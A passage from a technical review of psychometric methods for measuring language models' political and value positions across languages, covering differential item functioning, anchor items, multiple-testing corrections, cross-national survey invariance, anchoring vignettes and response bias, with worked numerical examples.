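All of these methods need a way to decide which English and Spanish respondents have the same position. Item response theory usually relies on anchor items, which the analyst assumes work the same way in both languages. The Mantel-Haenszel method and logistic regression use the total score, so in effect every item in the total is an anchor. Leaving the tested item out of the total does not help if other items are also faulty.

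*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a bad anchor reverses the results. Two groups answer five items, and the true differences in log odds at the same trait level are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Using the fifth item as the anchor sets its difference to zero. This raises the second group's estimated trait by 0.8 and changes the differences to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three sound items now seem faulty, and the worst one seems sound. Both versions predict the same answers, so the data cannot show which is right.

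One solution, which resembles alignment, is to choose the version with the smallest sum of absolute differences. The sum is 1.4 for the true version and 2.6 for the false one. This amounts to assuming that the median item has no DIF, so, like alignment, it fails when most items have DIF in the same direction.

Another common approach, purification, starts by using all items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the tests until the set of anchors stops changing. This is circular because the anchors determine the scale used to test the items, and the test results determine the anchors. Wallin and Huang point out that a stable set may still contain faulty items. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), the outcome may also depend on the initial set and on whether the procedure adds or removes items.

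Choosing anchors from the same data also makes the later tests look more certain than they are. Ordinary confidence intervals treat the anchors as known in advance, so they do not account for the chance that other data would have led to different ones. The 2021 paper selects no anchors and instead uses the smallest-sum rule with confidence intervals designed for it. These intervals are valid only if the rule's assumption is true.

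An analyst can also compare pairs of items instead of trying to find the faulty one. In Wallin and Huang's example, the fourth and fifth items differ by 0.2 regardless of the anchor. Such a comparison shows that two items behave differently relative to each other, but not which one is faulty.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing many items in several languages produces false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. The analyst sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and compares each with (rank / m) × 0.05. The analyst then flags the item with the largest p-value that is below its limit, and every item with a smaller p-value. With p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three items. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares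 every p-value with 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 and flags only the first.

Stewart and colleagues instead simulated 5,000 data sets in which no item had DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of these maximums. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at about 5 percent if the simulation's statistical model is right.

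### When the same models answer in both languages

Like standard multi-group factor analysis, the standard Mantel-Haenszel test assumes independent respondents. Its standard error would be wrong if the 120 English and 120 Spanish respondents in the example were the same 120 language models.

For paired agree-disagree answers, the McNemar test counts only the models that change their answer:

χ² = (agree only in English − agree only in Spanish)² / (agree only in English + agree only in Spanish)

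In the example, 60 respondents agree in English and 39 in Spanish. If they are the same models and 34 agree in both languages, then 26 agree only in English and 5 only in Spanish. The test statistic is 21² / 31 = 14.2, far above the 5 percent cut-off of 3.84. This test accounts for the pairing but does not test for DIF, because the models may have moved left on every question, not just this one.

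To test for DIF, the evaluator has to compare the change on one item with the change on the anchors. With answers on a numerical scale and all items scored in the same direction, this takes one subtraction per model:

item shift = (Spanish − English answer on the item) − (average Spanish − English difference on the anchors)

If a model's answer to the item is 1 point lower in Spanish and its anchor answers are 0.3 points lower on average, the item shift for that model is −0.7. The evaluator then tests whether the average item shift across models differs from zero. This simple method works if answers to the item vary with the trait about as strongly as answers to the anchors do. If not, the evaluator needs a factor or item response model with a separate but correlated trait for each language.

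Models from the same developer are not independent either. Stewart and colleagues warn that shared training may inflate the DIF they found between developers. The evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole families of related models at random, keeping each model's answers in both languages together, and recalculating the average item shift each time. The spread of these averages gives the standard error.

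### What DIF analyses of language models have found

The most detailed test across languages concerns mathematics and general knowledge. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two English benchmarks and their translations. They fitted the one- and two-parameter models separately in each language, along with a three-parameter model that adds the chance of guessing correctly. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the languages agreed on the ranking of the items.

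| | Maths problems (MGSM) | Knowledge questions (Global MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages | 11 | 7 |
| Items per language | 250 | 400 |
| Agreement on difficulty (W, one-parameter model) | 0.544 | 0.514 to 0.659 by subject |
| Agreement on discrimination (W, two-parameter model) | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319 by subject |
| Tested items with DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
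| Average shift in difficulty (log odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Items that are hard in English are usually hard in other languages too, but items that separate strong from weak models in English often do not do so in other languages. Imprecise estimates cannot fully explain this. Dhar and colleagues split the models in half and used each half to estimate the maths items' discrimination parameters, which measure how well an item separates strong from weak models. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.61 within the same language, compared with 0.10 between languages.

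The DIF analysis used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. In the maths test, this left 187 items to test against 63 anchors. The analysis measured how much harder or easier each of the 187 was in translation than in English, after adjusting for the anchors, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Among flagged items in both benchmarks, the average shift was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the probability of a correct answer.

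In the knowledge test, the analysis flagged between 21 and 27 percent of items in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69 percent in Swahili. Without Swahili, the average would be about 24 percent instead of 31.8.

These percentages are probably less exact than they look. Dhar and colleagues chose the anchors from the same answers they then analysed, and picked the most stable items by design. If none of the 63 maths anchors has DIF, the share among all 250 items is about 36 percent, not 48. They also tested only difficulty, because they could not find a set of items with stable discrimination to use as anchors. Discrimination varies so much between languages that some of this variation may appear as a shift in difficulty when the model assumes equal discrimination. The results by subject are also puzzling, because languages agreed more on the difficulty of science and medical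 questions than on that of other subjects, yet science, technology and mathematics had the most DIF (45.1 percent) and the humanities the least (23.5 percent).

The study still gives good reason not to assume that translated items work the same way, but its items have right answers, unlike political questions such as whether to support rent control. A bilingual reviewer can check whether a maths problem has the same correct answer in Telugu, and a model that does worse in Telugu has made more mistakes. The rates may also be very different for political questions, where a loaded word can matter more than the ability to read a language.

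Stewart and colleagues compared developers on items that concern a norm instead of knowledge. They tested 398 requests on 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models and sorted the models into three groups by overall tendency to refuse. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items. When they then matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, only one item was still flagged.

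A likely explanation is that the overall score combines several tendencies. Two models with the same total may differ in how readily they reproduce copyrighted text, and matching models on the total makes that difference look like DIF in the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower scores are calculated from the same items being tested and may have absorbed real differences between developers. A similar problem arises in school exams. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 exam items, and found that many of the words associated with DIF reflected minor topics the exams were meant to cover.

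Suppose models give more protectionist answers in Spanish than in other languages, but answer questions about taxes the same way. The trade items on a general economic scale would then show differential item functioning (DIF) even if the translations were perfect. Deleting those items would remove a real difference in behaviour, so an evaluator should first check whether the flagged items share a topic.

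In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese and English answers item by item. They gave nine models seven questionnaires five times in each language. The questionnaires had 157 items in total and included one on moral foundations and one on social dominance. For each item, they paired the Chinese and English answers by model and run and calculated the difference. They also used McNemar-type tests to compare how often an item got no valid answer.

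The differences were concentrated in some items and varied from model to model. Scores for authority, loyalty and purity tended to be higher in Chinese, and scores for fairness tended to be lower. Shao and colleagues say they do not interpret the item results as conventional DIF, because they did not adjust for a latent trait. If every authority item is higher in Chinese, the item differences may reflect a higher authority score overall. Subtracting the average change on the other authority items from each item's change would have been a step towards a DIF analysis, but nine models are too few to test individual items reliably.

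Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, had political items and a suitable statistical model, but only one language. They used item response theory and list DIF detection among its advantages. Their items were 105 statements they wrote on American economic and social policy. The respondents were two language models and four versions of them that the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Each of these six models answered every statement 105 times, and the researchers counted the repetitions as 630 separate respondents.

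No published study appears to have matched language-model respondents on the trait being measured and then tested political or value items for differential item functioning (DIF) between languages. Evaluators therefore do not know how many items in the common political questionnaires are affected, or in which direction.

### A design for political items

A DIF study of political items could start with 60 statements about a single construct, such as economic left-right position, because a mixture of topics can produce false DIF. A good source would be the pool of 1,643 political questions in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which come from the Political Compass and two Pew sources. Many of the Pew questions were written for Americans, so the researchers would need to select issues that also exist in the other countries, such as minimum wages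 or rail ownership.

Agreeing should be the left-wing answer to half of the statements and the right-wing answer to the other half. The Political Compass is unbalanced, with 36 right-wing and 20 left-wing statements by the same paper's count. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's psychological profile can change substantially depending on which direction the items point. An imbalance among the anchors would be especially harmful in a DIF analysis. If agreeing were the right-wing answer to every anchor and models agreed 0.25 points more with everything in Spanish, this would be measured as a move to the right. Every left-wing statement would then seem to have a DIF of 0.5 points.

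The researchers should choose the anchors before they collect any answers. Bilingual political scientists could rate how closely each translation matches the original in meaning and strength, without knowing how models respond to it. The ten best-rated statements in each direction would serve as anchors, and the other 40 statements would be the items to test. Repeating the analysis with different halves of the anchor set would show which results depend on the choice of anchors.

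Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that official versions of a questionnaire may differ psychometrically, so each statement needs two independent translations into every language. If only one translation shows DIF, its wording is the likely cause. If both do, the difference may come from the model or from the issue itself. Testing a second English wording of each statement would show how much DIF comes from rewording alone. The researchers could also plant a few errors, such as a translation deliberately harsher than the original, to check that the analysis finds them.

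The models should come from as many developers as possible and cover a wide range of positions. If they all lean left to about the same degree, the data will contain little information about how well each statement separates models with different positions. Versions trained towards the left and right, like those of Wachter and colleagues, would widen the range. Each model should answer every statement several times in each language, and the analysis should use its average answer and treat refusals separately.

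The number of models required depends on the smallest shift worth finding. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a given average item shift, the approximate formula is

n = (z × standard deviation / shift)²

For 40 tests with a Bonferroni correction, z is about 4.07. Suppose the item shift has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models on a four-point scale, which a pilot study would have to check. Detecting an average shift of half a point then takes about 43 independent models. If the models come in families of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, it takes 1.9 times as many, or about 80. Detecting a shift of 0.3 points with the same correlation would take about 220. A study the size of Dhar and colleagues' could therefore find large translation problems but would miss many moderate ones.

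To check the results, the researchers could split the developers into two halves and repeat the analysis in each. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses this approach for DIF between model families. It compares the fifth of the items with the most DIF in each half, which would overlap by 20 percent by chance. The study then pairs items that have high DIF in both halves with similar items that do not, and annotators label the content of each item without knowing which group it belongs to. Bilingual reviewers could label political statements in the same blind way, so that they would be less likely to invent an explanation for a flag that arose by chance.

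Finally, the researchers should calculate how much the flagged items change the total score. On the Political Compass, shifting the answer to one economic item by half a step between neighbouring answers changes the score by about 0.19 points on average, if all steps count equally. That hardly matters for a single item, but the same shift to the left on nine of the 18 economic items would lower the score by about 1.7 points, almost the entire difference between Mistral Large's English and Spanish scores.

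## What cross-national surveys of people have found

Cross-national surveys have a thousand or more respondents in each of dozens of countries, far more than there are independent language models, so they are better evidence of how well value questionnaires work across languages and cultures. They also matter for AI because many evaluations reuse their questions or compare models' answers with those of their respondents.

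### Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's ten values. The data came from 39,596 people in 19 European countries and Israel, who answered on a six-point scale.

Some values correlated too strongly for the factor model to separate them, so the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. They also let four portraits depend on a second value. They then tested the three levels of invariance across all 20 countries.

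| Level | CFI | RMSEA | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.91 | 0.01 | Accepted |
| Metric | 0.91 | 0.01 | Accepted |
| Scalar | 0.82 | 0.02 | Rejected |

At the last step, CFI dropped by nine times the usual limit of 0.01, although RMSEA hardly changed. Researchers can therefore use the seven values to study whether, for example, security is related to attitudes toward immigration in the same way in each country, but not to rank all 20 countries by how much their people value security.

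Some pairs of countries can still be compared. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts of five portraits differ between the countries, one each for tradition, conformity, universalism, benevolence and achievement. The model fitted acceptably with the remaining restrictions. In that model, Spaniards rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did, and conformity and tradition 0.10 points higher.

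The smaller difference is much less certain. Four portraits measure conformity and tradition, and the researchers freed the intercepts of two, so the comparison depends on the other two being sound. They used modification indices to choose which intercepts to free, but these indices cannot show which items are wrong. A slight difference in wording could produce a gap of 0.10, while a gap of 0.91 would require a large one.

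Better questions may make answers more comparable across countries. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) reports that Schwartz later revised the questionnaire and that other researchers found the new version approximately invariant across European countries.

### Emancipative values in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey covers a wider range of cultures, and its measures are less comparable across countries. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), Alemán and Woods tested the two dimensions of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map and two newer ones by Welzel, secular and emancipative values. They concluded that the newer dimensions were comparable only among a few advanced post-industrial democracies. Their test of emancipative values covered four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those four were represented by one country each.

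Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones, using the 2010–2014 survey of 60 countries. Welzel's index of emancipative values, which has twelve items in four components, measures how strongly people want control over their own lives and support the same for others.

| Component | What the items cover | Result across the ten zones |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether children should learn independence and imagination, and not obedience | Failed configural invariance |
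| Choice | Whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable | Approximately scalar invariant |
| Equality | Whether men should have priority in education, jobs and politics | Failed configural invariance |
| Voice | How much priority free speech and a say in government, work and community should have | Failed configural invariance |

In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, statistically insignificant or below 0.30. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* identifies the items on free speech and on men's priority for jobs as the most problematic. Sokolov had to remove the free speech item in five zones to get the factor model to work, and its loading was below 0.30 in two more. He removed the jobs item in three zones, and its loading was low in another two.

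The method may explain part of the failure. The autonomy and voice items ask respondents to pick priorities from a list, so choosing one makes them less likely to choose the others. This lowers the correlations between items, and ordinary factor analysis is not designed for such data. But the equality items also failed, even though they use agree-disagree scales.

Even the choice items did not pass the conventional test. CFI fell from 1.000 at the configural level to 0.911 with equal loadings and 0.557 with equal intercepts. The initial 1.000 is little evidence of good fit, because a single factor can normally reproduce the correlations among three items exactly.

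Sokolov then used approximate invariance, a Bayesian method that allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. He first assumed that 95 percent of these differences were within about 0.2 of zero, and the choice items passed. When he used the homosexuality item to set the scale instead, the test failed until he widened the range to about 0.44.

The main article describes the choice items as comparable across all countries in the survey, but the results in the supplement are more mixed. Even with the wider range, the 1999–2004 wave failed the comparability test until Sokolov let the homosexuality item's parameters vary between countries and excluded Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In several Muslim-majority countries, attitudes to homosexuality were only weakly related to attitudes to divorce and abortion. Sokolov attributes this to religion and law, not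 to the survey's design. If he is right, the item fails the test because of a real cultural difference.

### Do comparisons need invariance?

Welzel and Inglehart dispute that these tests settle whether their measures are valid. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that a value index can be valid at the country level even if its items barely correlate among individuals. They think researchers should judge an index mainly by its links to other facts about a country, such as its level of democracy. Sokolov quotes their estimate that their value measures explain 60 to 80 percent of the differences in such outcomes between about 100 countries.

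This success is real evidence that the scores contain information about countries. However, it is compatible with large errors for individual countries. Suppose true national values have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with democracy. Translation and response styles add an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each country's score. The correlation with democracy falls only to

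0.9 / √(1 + 0.5²) = 0.80

so the scores still explain about 65 percent of the differences in democracy. But the error in the difference between two countries has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, which is enough to reverse the order of many pairs. An evaluator who asks whether a model is further left in Spanish than in English faces the same problem, because a strong correlation across many models says little about the size of one difference.

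Measurement errors can also make predictions look better than they are. If respondents in some countries avoid extreme answers on every question, those countries' averages on two unrelated attitudes will both shift, which creates a correlation across countries. Sokolov checked for this in the correlation between the choice items and people's willingness to fight for their country. It was −0.499 with ordinary country averages and −0.443 after adjustment for measurement error, so the error explains only part of the relationship.

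An index can predict an outcome well even if some of its parts contribute little. The full emancipative index correlated at 0.830 with a measure of effective democracy, and its choice component alone correlated at 0.809. Choice and equality together explained 66 percent of the variation in democracy, compared with 69 percent for the whole index. The other two components could therefore measure something different in each country without weakening the prediction much.

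Welzel and Inglehart also describe their index as formative, meaning that its components define it and need not correlate, just as bread prices and rents need not rise together for a price index to be useful. Sokolov replies that researchers use the index as if its components were interchangeable signs of one underlying value, and that formative measures can be wrong too. For example, comparing two countries' price indexes gives the wrong result if one country records bread prices per pound and the other per kilogram. The same applies to the Political Compass if an evaluator treats its score as only a weighted sum of answers.

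In 2021, Welzel and other co-authors called non-invariance an overstated problem and offered an explanation for it. If almost everyone in a country chooses the lowest answer to several questions, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly. The loadings may then differ from those in other countries even though people understand the questions in the same way, much as in Meredith's case of response curves that flatten at the ends. In a 2022 reply, Meuleman and co-authors argued that ignoring non-invariance can distort conclusions, and pointed out that factor models for ordered answer categories can handle many of the cases Welzel describes. Sokolov used such a model, and the emancipative index still failed the invariance test.

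The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke object on different grounds, arguing that a valid comparison doesn't require full invariance and that partial invariance isn't automatically a better basis for one. When items give different estimates of the difference between two groups, researchers have to decide which items belong in the comparison, because a fit index cannot determine this.

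In the earlier four-item example, averaging all the items puts the models 0.25 points further left in Spanish, while freeing the fourth intercept gives no difference. If a translator made the fourth statement harsher, zero is the better estimate. If that statement is about rent control and models really do favour it more in Spanish, 0.25 may be the better estimate, because rent control is part of economic policy. So under Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument, invariance is less of a pass-or-fail requirement, but the cause of the difference still matters.

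### Anchoring vignettes

In a 2004 paper, the political scientist Gary King and his co-authors proposed a way to correct for differences in how people use an answer scale. They compared political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence the government, in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexicans did, which was implausible because Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seventy years.

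The method has three steps:

1. Respondents rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
2. They use the same scale to rate fictional people in short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. In one, a woman without clean water supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win. In another, a man without clean water cannot vote and suffers in silence.
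3. The researchers replace each self-rating with its position relative to that respondent's ratings of the vignettes.

Suppose a Chinese respondent chooses 3 out of 5 for herself, 4 for the man who cannot vote and 5 for the woman. A Mexican respondent chooses 2 for himself, 1 for the man and 4 for the woman. The Chinese respondent gives herself the higher rating, but she places herself below both fictional people, while the Mexican respondent places himself between them. Two vignettes allow five positions, scored from 1 to 5: below both, equal to the lower one, between them, equal to the higher one and above both. The Chinese respondent therefore gets a 1 and the Mexican respondent a 3. In the actual study, this correction reversed the order of the two countries.

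The method works only if respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the fictional people, and if respondents in both countries understand each vignette as describing the same level of influence.

Evaluators could try vignettes with language models. Suppose a model places itself at 4 on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 in English and at 3 in Spanish. It also places a fictional voter with a fixed set of policy views at 3 in English and 2 in Spanish. The model is one point to the right of the voter in both languages, so the shift between languages probably comes from how it uses the scale. Vignettes can help evaluators detect the uniform shifts that invariance tests miss, if the assumptions hold.

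The first assumption is doubtful for models. Developers may train a model to stay neutral about its own politics, in which case it could place fictional voters accurately and still choose 5 for itself. Evaluators who applied the correction would then mistake a refusal to take sides for a centrist position. The method is more promising for judge models, because a judge rates the vignettes and the texts being evaluated in the same way and doesn't have to describe itself. Evaluators would still have to check that the translated vignettes express the same positions.

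### Benchmarks that compare models with countries

Some benchmarks score a model by its distance from a country's average answer. Any error in that average becomes part of the score, even if the model's answers are perfectly reliable.

Suppose a country's true average on a five-point question is 3, model A answers 2 and model B answers 3.8. Model B is closer, at a distance of 0.8 compared with 1.0 for model A. If the wording in that country's language lowers the measured average to 2.75, the distances become 0.75 for model A and 1.05 for model B. The benchmark now ranks model A as closer to the country's values, although neither the models nor the population's views have changed.

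*People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses distances from individual respondents instead of national averages, but it has a similar problem. The study compares ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers used the most common answer. For each person and question, the score is

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

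The researchers average this over questions and then over the people in each country. Across the ten models, alignment was highest for Sweden and lowest for Bulgaria, with a gap of about 0.09. On a five-point question, one step changes the score by 0.2. To explain the whole gap, measurement error would have to move answers by almost half a step on average, consistently away from the models' answers in Bulgaria or toward them in Sweden. This seems unlikely, but much smaller errors could change the order of countries with similar scores.

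The researchers also reweighted the countries to have similar mixes of age, education, income and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed, so population composition is unlikely to explain them. However, a translation that affects how everyone in a country answers would produce the same result as a real national difference.

Response styles, such as a tendency to choose extreme answers, can also affect alignment scores. If a model always answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 2 or 4 have an alignment of 0.8 with it, and people who answer 1 or 5 have an alignment of 0.6. Two countries could therefore have the same average answer but different alignment scores. The researchers found that extreme answering did not explain their main results but could affect some patterns, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and a Mistral model that often chose the midpoint.

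The study cites Davidov and colleagues as evidence that the survey's concepts are stable enough to compare across countries. Davidov and colleagues found support for comparing relationships between values, but they rejected the scalar invariance needed to compare the levels of those values across all 20 countries. Their paper also covers only the 21 portraits, not the survey's questions on topics such as climate change and European unification, and its sample did not include Bulgaria. A stronger check would recalculate the alignment scores for pairs of countries using only items that work similarly in both.

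GYROval, the benchmark that Didenko and colleagues published in September 2026, does not use national averages. Its 224 scenarios cover Inglehart and Welzel's two axes. The researchers do not place models on the map of countries, because a model's share of emancipative or secular choices has different units from a country's factor score.

Like the human index, the benchmark still combines autonomy, choice, equality and voice into one emancipative axis, and only choice was approximately comparable in Sokolov's analysis. He tested survey questions, so his results do not show that the new scenarios fail as well. But two models can get the same emancipative score from different components, and scoring the four separately would reveal this.

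Didenko and colleagues reject measurement invariance for their scores and claim only that the ranking of the models is stable. The 20 models chose the emancipative or secular option 57 percent of the time when acting as an agent and 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The average rank correlation between roles was 0.65 on the emancipative axis and 0.35 on the secular one. Both are above chance, but the second is low enough to allow large changes in rank. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked 4th on the secular axis in one role and 18th in another.

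Some of the stability may also come from the order of the options. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the emancipative or secular option, that option came second, and the main experiment never reversed the order. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher on both axes in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot study, but they kept no record of the pilot's size or the models it covered. They plan to repeat the test with the options in both orders.

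## Whether models' answers have the structure a questionnaire assumes

Cross-national surveys can test a questionnaire because thousands of people with different views answer it. If they all gave the same answers, a factor analysis would have nothing to analyse. With language models, it is not obvious what counts as a respondent.

### Who counts as a respondent

An evaluator can treat each model as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues did with 56 models. The answers then vary because developers built and trained the models differently, and the evaluator can see which answers go together across models. This suits an evaluator who wants to rank models, but few models are independent of one another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pre-trained ones. They consider it an open question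 what a representative sample of models would be.

Another option is to have one model answer as many personas, which are short descriptions of fictional people. The variation then comes from the descriptions and from what the model has learned about how such people answer. This can show how well a model simulates a population, but not what position it takes without a persona, since a model answering as a retired trade unionist should sound left-wing.

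A third option is to ask one model the same questions many times, so that the variation comes from random sampling. Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage in 70 percent of runs and rent control in 70 percent of runs. If each statement is sent in a separate request, the answers are independent, and the model supports both policies in 49 percent of runs. The correlation between the answers is zero, so a factor analysis would find no common factor even though the model usually takes the left-wing side. Correlations can appear if the model sees its earlier answers, but then they measure how one answer influences the next.

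Repeated answers add little to the number of independent respondents. Wachter and colleagues, for example, had 105 runs of each of six models. If 90 percent of the variance were between models, the effective number of respondents for estimating an average would be

630 / (1 + 104 × 0.9) = 6.7

The structure can also depend on the choice of respondents. For example, models from cautious developers might avoid supporting either tax rises or drug legalisation, which would make the two answers positively correlated across models. The same answers could be negatively correlated when a single model plays different voters.

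*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses the Q-sort, a method that works even with a single model. Respondents arrange statements by priority, and the analysis groups people with similar arrangements instead of items with similar answers. The study found three groups among 35 people who sorted 140 value statements, and an evaluator can compare one model's arrangement with each group's. Sorting also prevents a respondent from agreeing with everything, because moving one statement up moves others down. However, only five people defined the smallest group, and a Q-sort shows a respondent's priorities but not how strongly they support any statement.

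### Fitting human factor models

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item test of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Each model answered as 100 personas. The table shows the comparative fit index (CFI) when the prompt included the model's earlier answers.

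| | Each trait alone | Each trait with three subscales | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 (a different Big Five test) |

The study treats a fit score of 0.95 as acceptable. With an added factor for the tendency to agree, the factor model reached or came close to this score on human answers, but its estimation never converged on the language models' answers. Sühr and colleagues therefore could not begin a multi-group test, which compares loadings between groups and makes sense only if the factor model fits within each group.

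These results are not clear-cut. A hundred answer sheets are few for 60 items, which can lower the CFI by itself, and the factor model fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's when each trait was analysed alone. The models are also three years old. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely a scale's items correlate, averaged 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.87 for people, although the factor model fitted Llama 2's answers very badly. This is the most useful finding for later evaluations because it shows that a high alpha is no evidence that a scale measures the intended trait.

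The 2026 position paper treats such results as a failure of measurement invariance between people and models. One example is the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on openness was 0.60, so openness explained 36 percent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so openness explained only 6 percent. Either the item works differently for GPT-4 or the trait does not apply to it, and Sühr and colleagues argue that in both cases the score cannot be read as a human personality score.

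The two loadings are not directly comparable, though, because one describes differences between people and the other differences between runs of a single model. The human counterpart to the GPT-4 figure would come from one person taking the test 100 times. Eighteen of the 60 items also had to be left out because GPT-4's answer to each of them never changed.

An evaluator who places models on the same scale as voters or politicians, as Barmettler did in Switzerland, needs evidence that the items work the same way for both. An evaluator who compares models' English and Spanish answers instead needs invariance between the languages, meaning that the items work the same way in each. A questionnaire could meet this second requirement even if the structure of its answers differs between models and people.

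Newer models reproduce some human structure when they have detailed personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. They compared the factors with those of the 263 employees in the full survey using Tucker's coefficient:

φ = Σ(model loading × human loading) / √(Σ model loading² × Σ human loading²)

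A φ of 1 means that the loadings are proportional. To find out how high φ would be by chance, the researchers shuffled the items in the models' results 500 times.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
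| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The work engagement questionnaire has the highest φ, but shuffled items match almost as well. This can happen when most items have similar loadings, because shuffling them then changes little. Only the work performance questionnaire gives strong evidence of a preserved structure, though the estimation failed for seven models.

The models' answers were also too coherent. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor accounted for a larger share of the common variance than it did in people's answers. An evaluator who simulated voters this way might find that economic and social attitudes form one dimension, even though they are separate among real voters.

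### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

In this invented example, four models rate a statement and a reverse-keyed version, which expresses the opposite view, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). As before, half the difference between a model's two ratings gives its position on the statement, and their average minus the midpoint of 3 gives its tendency to agree.

| Model | "The rich should pay more tax" | "The rich should pay less tax" | Support for higher taxes | Tendency to agree |
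|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Model A agrees with both statements and model D disagrees with both. They seem far apart on the first statement alone, but their support for higher taxes is the same.

If models differed only in their positions, those that agreed more with one statement would agree less with the other, and the correlation between the two columns of answers would be −1. If they differed only in their tendency to agree, it would be +1. Meyer and colleagues use this correlation, ρ, to estimate how much of the systematic variation between respondents is due to response bias:

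bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

In the example, ρ is 0.79, so the bias share is 89 percent. For the neuroticism items in the study, ρ was 0.68 among the 56 models, a bias share of 84 percent, and −0.82 among 20,993 people, a bias share of 9 percent.

Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations for the five traits fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which lowers the models' bias shares only from 81–90 percent to 78–87 percent. Larger open models were only slightly less biased, and the differences were not statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average than the open ones.

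Models can have a large bias share and still respond to the content of the questions. Suppose the tendency to agree has a standard deviation of 0.3 in both people and models, while positions have a standard deviation of 0.9 among people and 0.15 among models. The bias share is then 10 percent for people and 80 percent for models, although the bias is equally large. Similar training could make models' positions more alike. Models could then share a real political lean to the left while their ranking mostly reflected how readily they agree.

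The direction of the bias also varies. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues found that all three models they tested agreed too much, by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and about 0.75 for the other two on the measure in the table above. Meyer and colleagues found that some models agreed too much and others too little, so subtracting the same correction from every model's score would not work.

Response bias can make a poor scale look reliable. Suppose bias accounts for 0.85 of the systematic variance and position for 0.15. Two items worded in the same direction share both, so their covariance is 1. For two items worded in opposite directions, the covariance after reverse-scoring is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. In a long balanced scale, about half the pairs are of each kind, so the average covariance is only 0.15.

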